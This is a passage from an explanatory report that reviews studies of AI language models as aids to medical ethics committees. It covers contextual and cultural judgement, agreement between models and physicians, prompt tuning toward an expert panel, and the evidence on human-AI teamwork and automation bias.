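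A brief search in October 2026 found no test of issue-finding that used a model released that year. The newest models in the studies above date from 2025, and the Sephora experiment used older ones. Current models probably cover more of the standard issues, since the stronger models in the test by Hong and colleagues generally matched more of the experts' points. It is much less clear that current models raise fewer false alarms, because Hong and colleagues did not penalise irrelevant points and Hey and colleagues did not ask whether each issue deserved a committee's time.

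## Are people better at cultural and contextual judgement?

The case for leaving judgement to people assumes that they deal with culture and circumstances better than a model would. A model could fall short by misreading the facts it is given, by applying one set of values to patients and families who hold different ones, or by missing an important fact because nobody wrote it down. These problems need different remedies. Developers may be able to train a model to read more carefully, but training can't supply a detail that the nurse left out of her notes, such as a glance.

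### Familiar cases with one fact changed

In a classic medical ethics dilemma, parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child for religious reasons. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, gave models a version in which the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, according to a press release that SciTechDaily reprinted. The team also altered an old riddle in which a boy is hurt in a car accident with his father, and a surgeon cannot operate on the boy because "he's my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave that answer even though they were told that the surgeon was his father.

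A consultant who made the transfusion mistake in front of the parents would find it hard to regain their trust. However, the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. The team ran each question ten times on seven models, but the paper's main examples are ones on which models struggled, according to a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). The models are also old now.

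Nobody seems to have repeated the medical cases with models released in 2026. The closest study, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), took 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each version ten times. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults who tried some of the same items did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%).

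Memorisation seems to be part of the explanation. Some models, given the first 40% of each original riddle, could reproduce much of the rest almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. If the same is true of ethics cases, models will be least reliable on the dilemmas that textbooks discuss most, such as a family's request to hide a cancer diagnosis. Suppose a nurse reported that Mrs Haddad had clearly and freely asked her doctors to speak to her son instead. A model might still argue at length that she has a right to know, without taking her request into account.

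The riddle experiment probably understates how well current models would perform for a committee. The models had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder reports on an earlier test with slightly altered medical questions, in which the performance of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, dropped less than that of the others. Results in the riddle experiment also varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest, so a committee would learn little from a result for "AI" in general.

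People make mistakes of this kind too. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the error about the surgeon to the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested doctors and models on 100 medical questions in which the habitual answer is wrong. In one question, a patient is taking an anticoagulant, which would normally raise the suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%.

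The physicians outperformed the models only modestly, even though the team wrote the questions to exploit models' habits. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those. The questions test clinical reasoning rather than ethics, though both require much the same skill of noticing when a case differs from the usual one.

Misreading is probably the easiest of the three weaknesses for a committee to deal with. Members who know the case can see at once that a model has invented a refusal. A doctor who consults a chatbot about her own patient can also see it if she reads the answer carefully. Misreading is more dangerous when the reader knows the case only from the model's summary. It is also not the only problem. In *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios*, incomplete understanding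 of the context accounted for three of 13 errors, and "ethical misalignment" for seven.

### Agreement among doctors and among models

Opponents of AI advice worry that a model will apply the same values to everyone, and an early result seemed to confirm this. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 write 1,248 multiple-choice questions on topics from an American ethics manual. Each model answered all of them, and twelve physicians from different countries answered a random tenth. The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time and the physicians 55.9%. For example, the models all favoured strict confidentiality for a teenager asking about sexual health, while some of the physicians would have made an exception if the teenager or someone else was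 at risk.

The preprint suggests that such consistency could make models useful as consultants. But the three models learned from much the same texts, so they may agree for that reason and share the same mistakes. The models also wrote the questions, which may have suited them. Physicians agreed with the models 57.9% of the time, slightly more often than with one another. By this measure, a doctor seeking a second opinion would have been no more likely to disagree with a model than with a colleague.

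Newer models agree less than the word "uniform" suggests. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 yes-or-no dilemmas to five models, three times each. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Since the models said no more often than yes, they would have agreed on about 53% of the cases by chance. Kappa (κ) corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

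κ = (0.79 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.55

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement, so 0.55 is moderate. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, endorsed the proposed action in 17% of its answers, compared with 39% to 44% for the others. A hospital that chose a small model to keep patient files on its own servers might therefore also get one that is much less likely to endorse proposed actions.

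Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers, so their results can't show which model gave the best advice. The scenarios were also short, with a median of 18 words. At that length, Mrs Haddad's case might read, "An 81-year-old woman has pancreatic cancer. Her three children ask the doctors not to tell her the diagnosis." This version leaves out the son who interprets for her, the proposal to disguise the chemotherapy and anything she might have said herself. An experienced consultant would ask questions, but the models had to answer yes or no. Their median confidence ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

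In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared models with doctors on fuller cases. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and two physicians approved each one. Every dilemma offers two medically reasonable options, such as detaining a psychiatric patient or discharging him. Twenty-five American physicians chose an option in each case, and twelve models each answered every case ten times. The physicians often disagreed (κ was 0.24), and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. In 82% of the cases, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten.

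The models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians. A committee member who gets the same answer from a model three times has therefore learned nothing about whether reasonable people would agree with it. But comparing one model's ten answers with the answers of 25 doctors isn't quite fair, because a single doctor would probably repeat herself too. The lack of variation is a problem for a hospital that replaces a whole committee with one model, but much less so for a committee that treats a model's answer as one opinion among several. Some models are also less consistent. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* reports that the two models sometimes gave completely contradictory answers to identical requests.

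### Estimating which principles a model favours

Chandak and colleagues also tried to infer from these choices how much weight each doctor or model gives to the four principles. For each option, they recorded whether it promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). They then subtracted the second option's score from the first's. If detaining the patient violates autonomy and discharging him promotes it, the difference for autonomy is −2. A statistical model uses the four differences (Δ) to predict how likely someone is to choose the first option:

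log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

The weights (*w*) that best fit a doctor's or a model's choices show how strongly each principle influences those choices. Chandak and colleagues converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Eight of the twelve models had profiles within the range of individual physicians. For the other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, autonomy's share was only 6% to 13%.

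A gap like that could matter a great deal to a patient who wants to refuse treatment. But converting the weights into percentages exaggerates the differences in the underlying choices. If one principle's weight is 0.3 higher than another's, its share is about three times as large, even though an extra 0.3 would shift an even choice to 65 to 35 at most. The shares also depend on who scored the options. When other physicians scored them again, only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, so the finding that some models are outliers is more reliable than the exact figures.

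The twelve models differed in their values about as much as the physicians did. But each model's values are fairly fixed, and most hospitals will probably use only one or two models. A patient whose doctor gives little weight to autonomy can ask for another doctor, but would find it harder to avoid a model that every doctor in the hospital consults.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) makes the harsher claim that models do not adapt their moral reasoning to the problem at all. It scored models' explanations on a scale of moral development and found almost the same level across six dilemmas, from 5.28 for a stolen-food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem. People usually vary more. But the scale measures how sophisticated the reasons are, not what the model recommends, and a good ethicist might also score highly on every case. Chandak and colleagues found that models do respond to relevant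 changes. Rewording the ethically important sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, while reversing their meaning changed 23%. The models may have been right to keep some of the other 77% the same, because one reversed fact need not outweigh the rest of the case.

Their results also offer some support for using models as checkers. On average, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the principles at stake on the two sides of a dilemma, even though the models then firmly favoured one side. A committee could use the explanation and ignore the verdict.

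Models do very well where experts agree. In *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics*, Sokol (2026) gave them eleven scenarios about professional boundaries that he uses to teach clinicians accused of misconduct. Four professors of medical ethics set the answers. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 22 out of 22, and DeepSeek scored 21. But Sokol had discarded at least one scenario, about a doctor who mentions a celebrity patient to a relative, because the professors disagreed about which of the four responses was worst. Full marks on this test therefore show that a model knows the profession's settled rules, but not how it handles questions that divide experts.

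Local circumstances can also give people reason to question a rule that most accept. In one dilemma in *Virtue in Medical Practice*, 84% of respondents would not pursue a personal relationship with a patient, and many cited professional guidance. Among the 16% who would, one of the most common reasons was that everyone the doctor met in that setting would be a patient. Those respondents may have been wrong, but a committee advising a doctor in such a place should at least discuss their reason, and a model that has learned the standard answer may not raise it.

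### Other cultures and languages

There is little evidence on culture itself, even though people often cite it as a reason to keep models out of ethical decisions. Chandak and colleagues used cases in English and American doctors. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) presents a method for getting models to set out several ethical standpoints instead of one, but its experiments were also in English, and it calls for versions specific to languages and regions. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* sorted 27 papers by their main ethical issue and put only one under culture and equity.

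There are reasons to expect cultural bias in AI models. In their 2024 preprint, Soffer and colleagues cite work by Rao and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 reasoned well about ethics but leaned towards Western values. They also point out that the four principles are most prominent in Western bioethics. A model could therefore apply the principles correctly and still treat a family's part in a decision mainly as a threat to the patient's autonomy, even in families where leaving the patient to decide alone would mean abandoning them.

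Researchers have begun to build tests for other traditions. *MedEthicEval* (2025), for example, evaluates models on Chinese medical ethics. These tests are useful, but a high score would show that a model knows those norms, not what a particular Chinese patient in Manchester wants. She may have moved there at four, or nursed a sister who died without being told her diagnosis. If a model infers her wishes from her surname, it replaces a Western assumption with a stereotype. People do this too, and a hurried doctor may believe she is being culturally sensitive when she does.

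People can judge the same case differently depending on the language they use. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, people who judged an intensive care dilemma in their first language rated one option, moving badly injured patients into intensive care, as more moral than people who used their second language did. The models' ratings of this option resembled people's, but the models were more bound by rules on using a patient's organs to save others. A committee that works in Amharic or Japanese cannot assume that results from English tests will apply to it. Mrs Haddad might also answer differently in halting English, which is another reason to find her a professional interpreter.

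### What nobody wrote down

Nearly all these tests begin with a written case whose contents someone has already chosen. Chandak and colleagues state the patient's or family's wishes in every vignette and try to rule out any third option. They need to do this to compare answers, but acknowledge that it leaves out gathering information, consulting others and negotiating, which take up most of the day for many ethics consultants.

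Press coverage has presented one small study as evidence of what human ethicists add. The University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes how a medical student, a physician and the ethicist Kenneth Goodman gave three scenarios to five chatbots and compared the answers with Goodman's opinions:

- A patient refused robotic surgery, although her surgeon no longer trusted her own skill without the robot. All five chatbots accepted conventional surgery as one legitimate option. Goodman said that the patient should have the robotic operation, which was the standard of care, or go to another hospital.
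- A dying patient could not make decisions and had not named anyone to make them. The chatbots suggested leaving the decision to an ethics committee or the treating doctors. Goodman said that only a surrogate could make it, and that the law typically requires hospitals to look for one among family and friends.
- Could a chatbot act as a patient's surrogate? Four chatbots said no and the fifth avoided the question. Goodman thought it might be possible, if the chatbot could report what the patient would have wanted.

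Goodman and the chatbots had the same written scenarios, so none of these disagreements arose because he knew more about the patient. In the first disagreement, he drew a firmer conclusion from the surgeon's loss of skill. In the second, he knew the law, and the chatbots' answers resembled the legal oversights in the publishing cases. In the third, he was more open-minded about AI than the chatbots were. The study compares 2024 chatbots with one person, who was also a co-author, so it cannot show that ethicists are better in general. It also does not test bedside knowledge.

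The better argument for bedside knowledge is that medical records leave out much of what happened. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that a phrase such as "comfort care" can stand for a whole course of clinical judgement, ethical thought and emotion. A note that reads "family agrees to comfort care" may describe a decision that everyone reached calmly together, or a daughter who stopped arguing because she had to leave. Staff who were in the room know which it was, but the note alone doesn't show this to a model or a committee member.

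The advantage therefore belongs to people who go and ask those affected. American ethics consultants do not always visit the bedside, and those who don't may know little more than what is in the patient's chart. Research committees have even less contact, and judge, for example, how parents of premature babies will respond to an information sheet, usually without having met any of those parents.

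A model could in principle help close the gap by identifying what the committee needs to find out. Kim and colleagues included an option to seek more information in 53 of their 100 questions, because doctors often have to decide whether they know enough to act. In one case they discuss, a patient seems unconscious and GPT-4o failed to choose the right first step, which was to try to wake him. Someone at the bedside would probably have spoken to him without thinking of it as a step. Newer models may point out missing facts more readily, and a committee can instruct a model to do so, but a person still has to go to the ward to gather them.

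### How well committees know the people affected

If people's main advantage is that they know or can find out how local people live, committees should be able to show that they have or can get this knowledge. The Common Rule requires an American review board to draw on members of diverse race, gender and cultural background who are sensitive to community attitudes, but this requirement only covers who sits on the board. Nobody seems to have given committees a set of culturally unfamiliar cases and asked the communities concerned to assess the advice, so there is no human score to compare with a model's.

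The indirect evidence is mixed. The doctors and nurses who do much of the ethics consultation in US hospitals know a great deal about illness, but they don't learn in training what it is like to depend on a cousin for a lift to the clinic. A committee without disabled members could unanimously underestimate a disabled patient's quality of life. Even the Addis Ababa board members, who knew their city far better than any model, had limited expertise in traditional medicine.

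The surveys above do not support the claim, sometimes made by defenders of human judgement, that disagreement among doctors shows they are responding to context. Every physician in the study by Chandak and colleagues read the same words about the same patients, so the differences between their answers came from the physicians. Soffer and colleagues attribute such differences partly to doctors' personal, cultural and professional backgrounds. Patients do not receive more sensitive care when their treatment depends on which doctor is on duty than when it depends on a model.

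People disagree even about which principles are at stake. When eight physicians rescored the 50 dilemmas for Chandak and colleagues, any two of them agreed on 59% of the labels for whether an option promoted a principle, violated it or did neither. Most of the disagreements were about whether a principle was involved at all, rather than whether the option promoted or violated it. This fits the objection that identifying issues already takes judgement, and it means that people make that judgement differently.

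A good committee can correct itself. Members from different backgrounds can challenge one another, and if none of them knows how a community will regard a study, they can invite someone who does. The New Zealand group that examined the algorithm for predicting death included Māori and consumer members, who knew what a prediction might mean to people like them. A committee of five senior doctors who consult no one else has much less of an advantage over a model, and may be slower to admit what it does not know.

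### Training a model to agree with a panel

If people judge context better, one response is to adjust the model until it agrees with them. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, tried this with 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses to go to hospital after his wife has called an ambulance. Five physicians, from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, answered the cases, and their majority answer became the standard. The team then improved each model's instructions until they could not reduce disagreements further.

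| Model | Matching answers before (of 44) | Matching answers after | κ before | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 | 39 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 38 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

After the changes, the models agreed with the panel about as well as the physicians had agreed with one another (κ = 0.77). The physicians' agreement was far higher than in the study by Chandak and colleagues (κ = 0.24), probably because most of the autonomy cases had a fairly clear answer. How much physicians disagree evidently depends a good deal on which cases researchers choose.

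Some of the improvement came from correcting plain mistakes. In one case, a teacher brings Rachel, aged nine, to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery but is not an emergency. Gemini's first answer was that the surgeon could operate because surgery was in Rachel's interest, and it did not take into account that her parents had not consented. Almost any panel in the world would have objected to that answer, so the correction reflected more than the habits of five American doctors.

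But the new version of the question directed Gemini to the missing issue. ChatGPT had drafted it at the team's request, and it asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority" to proceed. As with the questions about consent in the Kyoto experiment, whoever words the question that way has already noticed the problem.

The team also measured the improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to improve the instructions. They describe no separate test set, so some of the gain may come from instructions that happen to suit those cases. METHAD, for example, did much better on the cases it had learned from than on new ones. Even on new cases, a closer match with the panel would mean better judgement only if the panel was right. If the five physicians gave too little weight to a teenager's wishes, a model that matched them perfectly would too.

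The result shows that instructions can shift a model's answers a long way, which is encouraging for committees that want a model to reflect local values. Chandak and colleagues are more cautious, and cite research suggesting that models are hard to steer away from their default values. To tell judgement from imitation, researchers would have to try the adjusted model on new cases in which a local detail should change the answer. For instance, the grandmother who agrees to Rachel's operation might have raised her since birth but have no legal papers. The researchers would also need a second panel, preferably in a country where families and the law treat grandparents differently. If the model still gave the first panel's answers there after being told the local law, it would have learned little beyond that panel's opinions.

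## Do committees decide better with a model than without one?

A model that is good at finding standard issues and a committee that is good at judging circumstances may not work well together. Members might reject the model's best suggestions, accept its worst, or stop looking for problems after reading its list. The most relevant trials involved doctors making diagnoses, members of the public reading an advice column, and a hospital's cancer specialists. None took place in a working ethics committee, so any claim that committees decide better with a model is still an inference from other kinds of work.

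### Better than either alone

Complementarity has a simple formal test. Let H be the score of the people alone, M the score of the model alone, and T their score together, all on the same cases and the same measure. The team passes if

T > max(H, M)

where max(H, M) is the higher of the two separate scores. A weaker result, which researchers call augmentation, requires only that T is higher than H.

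If the law requires a committee to make the decision, augmentation is enough to make the model worth considering, meaning that the committee decides better with the model than without it. Complementarity, where the team also does better than the model alone, matters more when someone claims that the members improve the decisions. If the model alone would have scored higher than the team, the members are making the decisions worse by that measure, and keeping them needs another justification, such as accountability.

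To pass the stricter test, the people and the model must make different mistakes. A model that overlooks the same insurance problems as the committee is no help with insurance. The people must also be able to tell when to follow the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that shows how much this ability can vary between tasks. People got advice from an AI system that was right 73% of the time on each task. They identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the advice. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the advice, so they would have done better to copy the AI every time.

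If the person and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. A team could therefore have done better than either alone on both tasks, but it did so only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This hypothesis is worrying for small committees with little training.

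Committees that are only collecting issues have an advantage over the bird-watchers. A member who reads that a protocol has no plan for monitoring side effects can check the protocol and add the point without giving up any of her own. She only has to recognise a good point, which is usually easier than thinking of one. But if she would approve the study and the model recommends refusal, she can't combine the two answers in the same way.

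### What would count as a better decision

A disputed decision about consent has no correct label to check it against, unlike a photograph of a bird. Measuring how often committees agree with a panel of experts would not solve this problem, because the panel may be wrong too.

Blind grading is more promising. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, faced a milder version of the problem when they tested doctors on diagnosis, because several answers could be reasonable. They set a fixed correct answer only for the final diagnosis. Two physicians, who did not know whether a doctor or a model had written each answer, used a 19-point scheme to judge whether each suggested diagnosis was plausible, the evidence for and against it made sense, and the next steps were appropriate. Their scores agreed very closely (intraclass correlation 0.91), although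 they also reconciled any that were more than two points apart. Ethicists would probably agree less, as they did when they rated GPT-4's answers.

Judges may agree that some decisions are unacceptable even when they disagree about which is best. Ethicists could reasonably disagree about how much Mrs Haddad's son should decide for her if she has freely asked him to. Far fewer would accept giving her chemotherapy while telling her it was a treatment for her liver. A trial could therefore count how often committees recommend something that nearly all the judges reject. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly recommend measures that reflect how serious each mistake is, because people may be worth including if they prevent a few disastrous mistakes, even when an AI system is more accurate on average.

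Researchers could also look at what happens after the committee's decision, such as how often a study has to change its consent process because of a problem that reviewers could have foreseen. This would take longer, and a year without reported problems might only mean that nobody complained. But it would not depend entirely on the opinions of people who resemble the committee.

A good trial would probably measure both the issues a committee finds and the decision it reaches, because committees can notice the same issue and still disagree, as they did over opt-out consent for the premature babies.

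### Results from other kinds of work

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team did the same for generative AI, which produces text or images. Both papers report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

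| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The analyses draw on almost entirely different studies, so their agreement is impressive.

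The newer result is less solid than it looks from the number of papers. The −0.35 comes from only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons, the ones that included the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the experiments that fitted the overall pattern worst. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction of figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They warn that an average across such varied experiments implies little about any particular use.

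In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams did worse than the better partner working alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks rested on only 34 results and could not be distinguished from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea that needs a person with routine work that AI does well.

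Approving or refusing a study is a choice between options, while drawing up questions for the researchers is closer to creating something. This result therefore gives some support to using models to list questions but not to decide on approval. The comparison with creative work is only an analogy, because a poet loses nothing by deleting a suggested line, but a committee that deletes a valid warning may approve a dangerous study.

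Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. The team beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). If models are better at finding standard omissions, members who overrule them on those points will often be wrong. A committee that is better than the model at judging local circumstances has more to gain from the model's opinion on them, provided it remains willing to disagree.

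In more than 95% of the systems in the earlier experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer to the same question. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the plausible range ran from a substantial loss to a large gain. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and because the team tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. It is still the most direct support for dividing ethics work from general research on people and AI.

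### Reading the list too early

The benefit of a model may depend on when members see its output. In an invented example, a committee working alone finds 70% of the standard issues in its applications, such as a missing data security plan, and 70% of the contextual ones, such as clinic visits that would cost participants a day's wages. A model finds 90% of the standard issues and 20% of the contextual ones.

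If members review each application first, they miss 30% of the standard issues and 30% of the contextual issues. They then read the model's list and add its correct points. If the model's mistakes are independent of theirs, it will have found 90% of the standard issues they missed and 20% of the contextual ones. Coverage therefore rises from 70% to 97% for standard issues and from 70% to 76% for contextual issues.

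Now suppose members read the model's list first. The list looks thorough, so they search less carefully and find only 30% of what it missed. For standard issues, they find 30% of the remaining 10%, which brings the total found to 93%. For contextual issues, they find 30% of the remaining 80%, which brings the total to 44%.

| | Standard issues | Contextual issues | Average, with equal numbers of each |
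|---|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model alone | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Members review first, then read the list | 97% | 76% | 86.5% |
| Members read the list first | 93% | 44% | 68.5% |

The team that reads the list first does slightly worse than the committee did without a model, even though every point it took from the list was correct. Almost all the decline is in the contextual issues. A trial that measured only standard issues would show an improvement from 70% to 93%, and the hospital might buy the system because of that result.

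The result depends heavily on the numbers. If members who had read the list still found 70% of the issues it missed, the order would make no difference. If they found more than a third of those issues, they would still do better than the committee alone. If 80% of all issues were standard, the team that read the list first would find about 83% on average, compared with 70% for the committee alone and 76% for the model alone.

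Reviewing first also helps less if the committee and the model tend to miss the same issues. In the worst case, the model would list every standard issue the committee found, and the committee would find every contextual issue the model listed. Together they would then cover 90% of the standard issues and 70% of the contextual ones, an average of 80%. This is still better than either alone, because the model is stronger on standard issues and the committee on contextual ones. But members have to accept the model's valid points. If they rejected a third of those that were new to them, the 86.5% would fall to 81%. The example also leaves out false alarms, which would take up some of the time members need for their own search.

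### Does going first make people less thorough?

Everett and colleagues tested the order directly, though in diagnosis rather than ethics. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues had given doctors access to GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot. This did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did very well by itself. Everett and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. It analysed the case, pointed out where its answers agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised each suggested diagnosis.

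Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the model's analysis before answering. The others answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. Doctors averaged 75% without the model, 82% when they saw its analysis after answering and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored about nine percentage points higher. This is evidence against the invented example's assumption that people are much worse at searching after reading a model's list.

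However, this trial is not very strong evidence about ethics committees. The model averaged 87% by itself, so a doctor who deferred to it would have done well. The trial could not show what happens when a model is poor at half the task, which causes the damage in the example. The researchers also encouraged the doctors to challenge the model, but committee members at the end of a long agenda may not bother to do so.

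Neither group did better than the model alone, so the trial found augmentation but not complementarity. Some of the improvement among doctors who answered first may have come from looking at the case again, since no group reconsidered its answers without the model. The model also made some answers worse. When it gave a second opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

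The trial also showed that when people go first, the model can repeat their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A committee that pasted its own comments into the request might get them back reworded and mistake this for confirmation. Members can review first and still keep the model's mistakes independent of their own, but only if they give it the application without their comments.

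### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias does the most harm when a confident suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

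The drop was large even among people who had been reading mammograms for years. The product was wrong far more often than a hospital would knowingly accept, but users might be less watchful with a more accurate one. A research committee that has found no errors in fifty of a model's reports may read the next one less closely.

Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six invented cases, and about 70% did. The researchers left the suggestions correct for one group and inserted serious errors into them for the other. Doctors in the second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

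Training therefore did not fully protect these doctors, even though using the model was optional. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, based on earlier trials, that models may help doctors more when the doctors have had AI training or work within a process designed for collaboration. Both could be true, since training might teach people to get more from good advice without teaching them to recognise bad advice.

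Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. When the researchers used a computer to distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who had received no assessment, it did little better than guessing. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The specialists do not seem to have copied the chatbot, but the assessments might also have had hardly any influence on clinical decisions, helpful or harmful. The researchers did not plant errors to see who would catch them.

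An ethics committee might be better or worse than a lone doctor at catching a model's mistakes. One of five members might spot an error, but all five might also read the same report and each assume that someone else will check it. The most dangerous mistake would probably be false reassurance because, unlike a bad suggestion, it gives members nothing to argue with.

These experiments also do not show whether members would lose skill over the years. Everett and colleagues tested doctors who used the model for an hour. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates do not establish longer-term effects on learning or skill, and they cite research in high school mathematics on how generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. Pupils are probably more comparable to new committee members than to experienced ones. A proper test would give some committees a model for a year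 or two, take it away, and compare their unaided reviews with those of committees that never had one.

### When people distrust good advice

People can also lose the benefit of a model by dismissing its advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, studied this with twenty dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. The researchers had GPT-4 write its own answers after showing it one of Appiah's so that it could match his style.

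In the main experiment, 642 members of the public each saw five dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and chose between advice from a human expert and advice from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read the expert's and the AI's answers, correctly labelled, and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same answers without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

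Some of the rise from 27% to 47% may come from a change in the question, rather than from people overcoming a prejudice against AI once they saw how good its advice was. The first group said whose advice they would like to receive, while the others said which answer was more useful. Someone might find the AI's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person about her marriage. The difference between 46.8% and 53.7% is easier to interpret, because those two groups answered the same question about the same texts. Knowing that an AI had written an answer made people a little less likely to prefer it.

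None of this shows that GPT-4's advice was ethically better, because participants judged which answer seemed more useful, and a smooth answer may seem useful because it is pleasant to read. In a smaller pilot study, academics and clergy with expertise in ethics compared unlabelled answers and chose the AI's 55.5% of the time, but there were only 11 of them, and the result was compatible with no preference.

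In four of the dilemmas, participants who saw both answers chose the AI less often than those who had seen neither. Appiah had given clear directions in these cases, while GPT-4's answers were more abstract. These dilemmas were also less emotional than the others, involving such things as moving somebody's unattended beach gear. Committees that want a quick decision might react in the same way.

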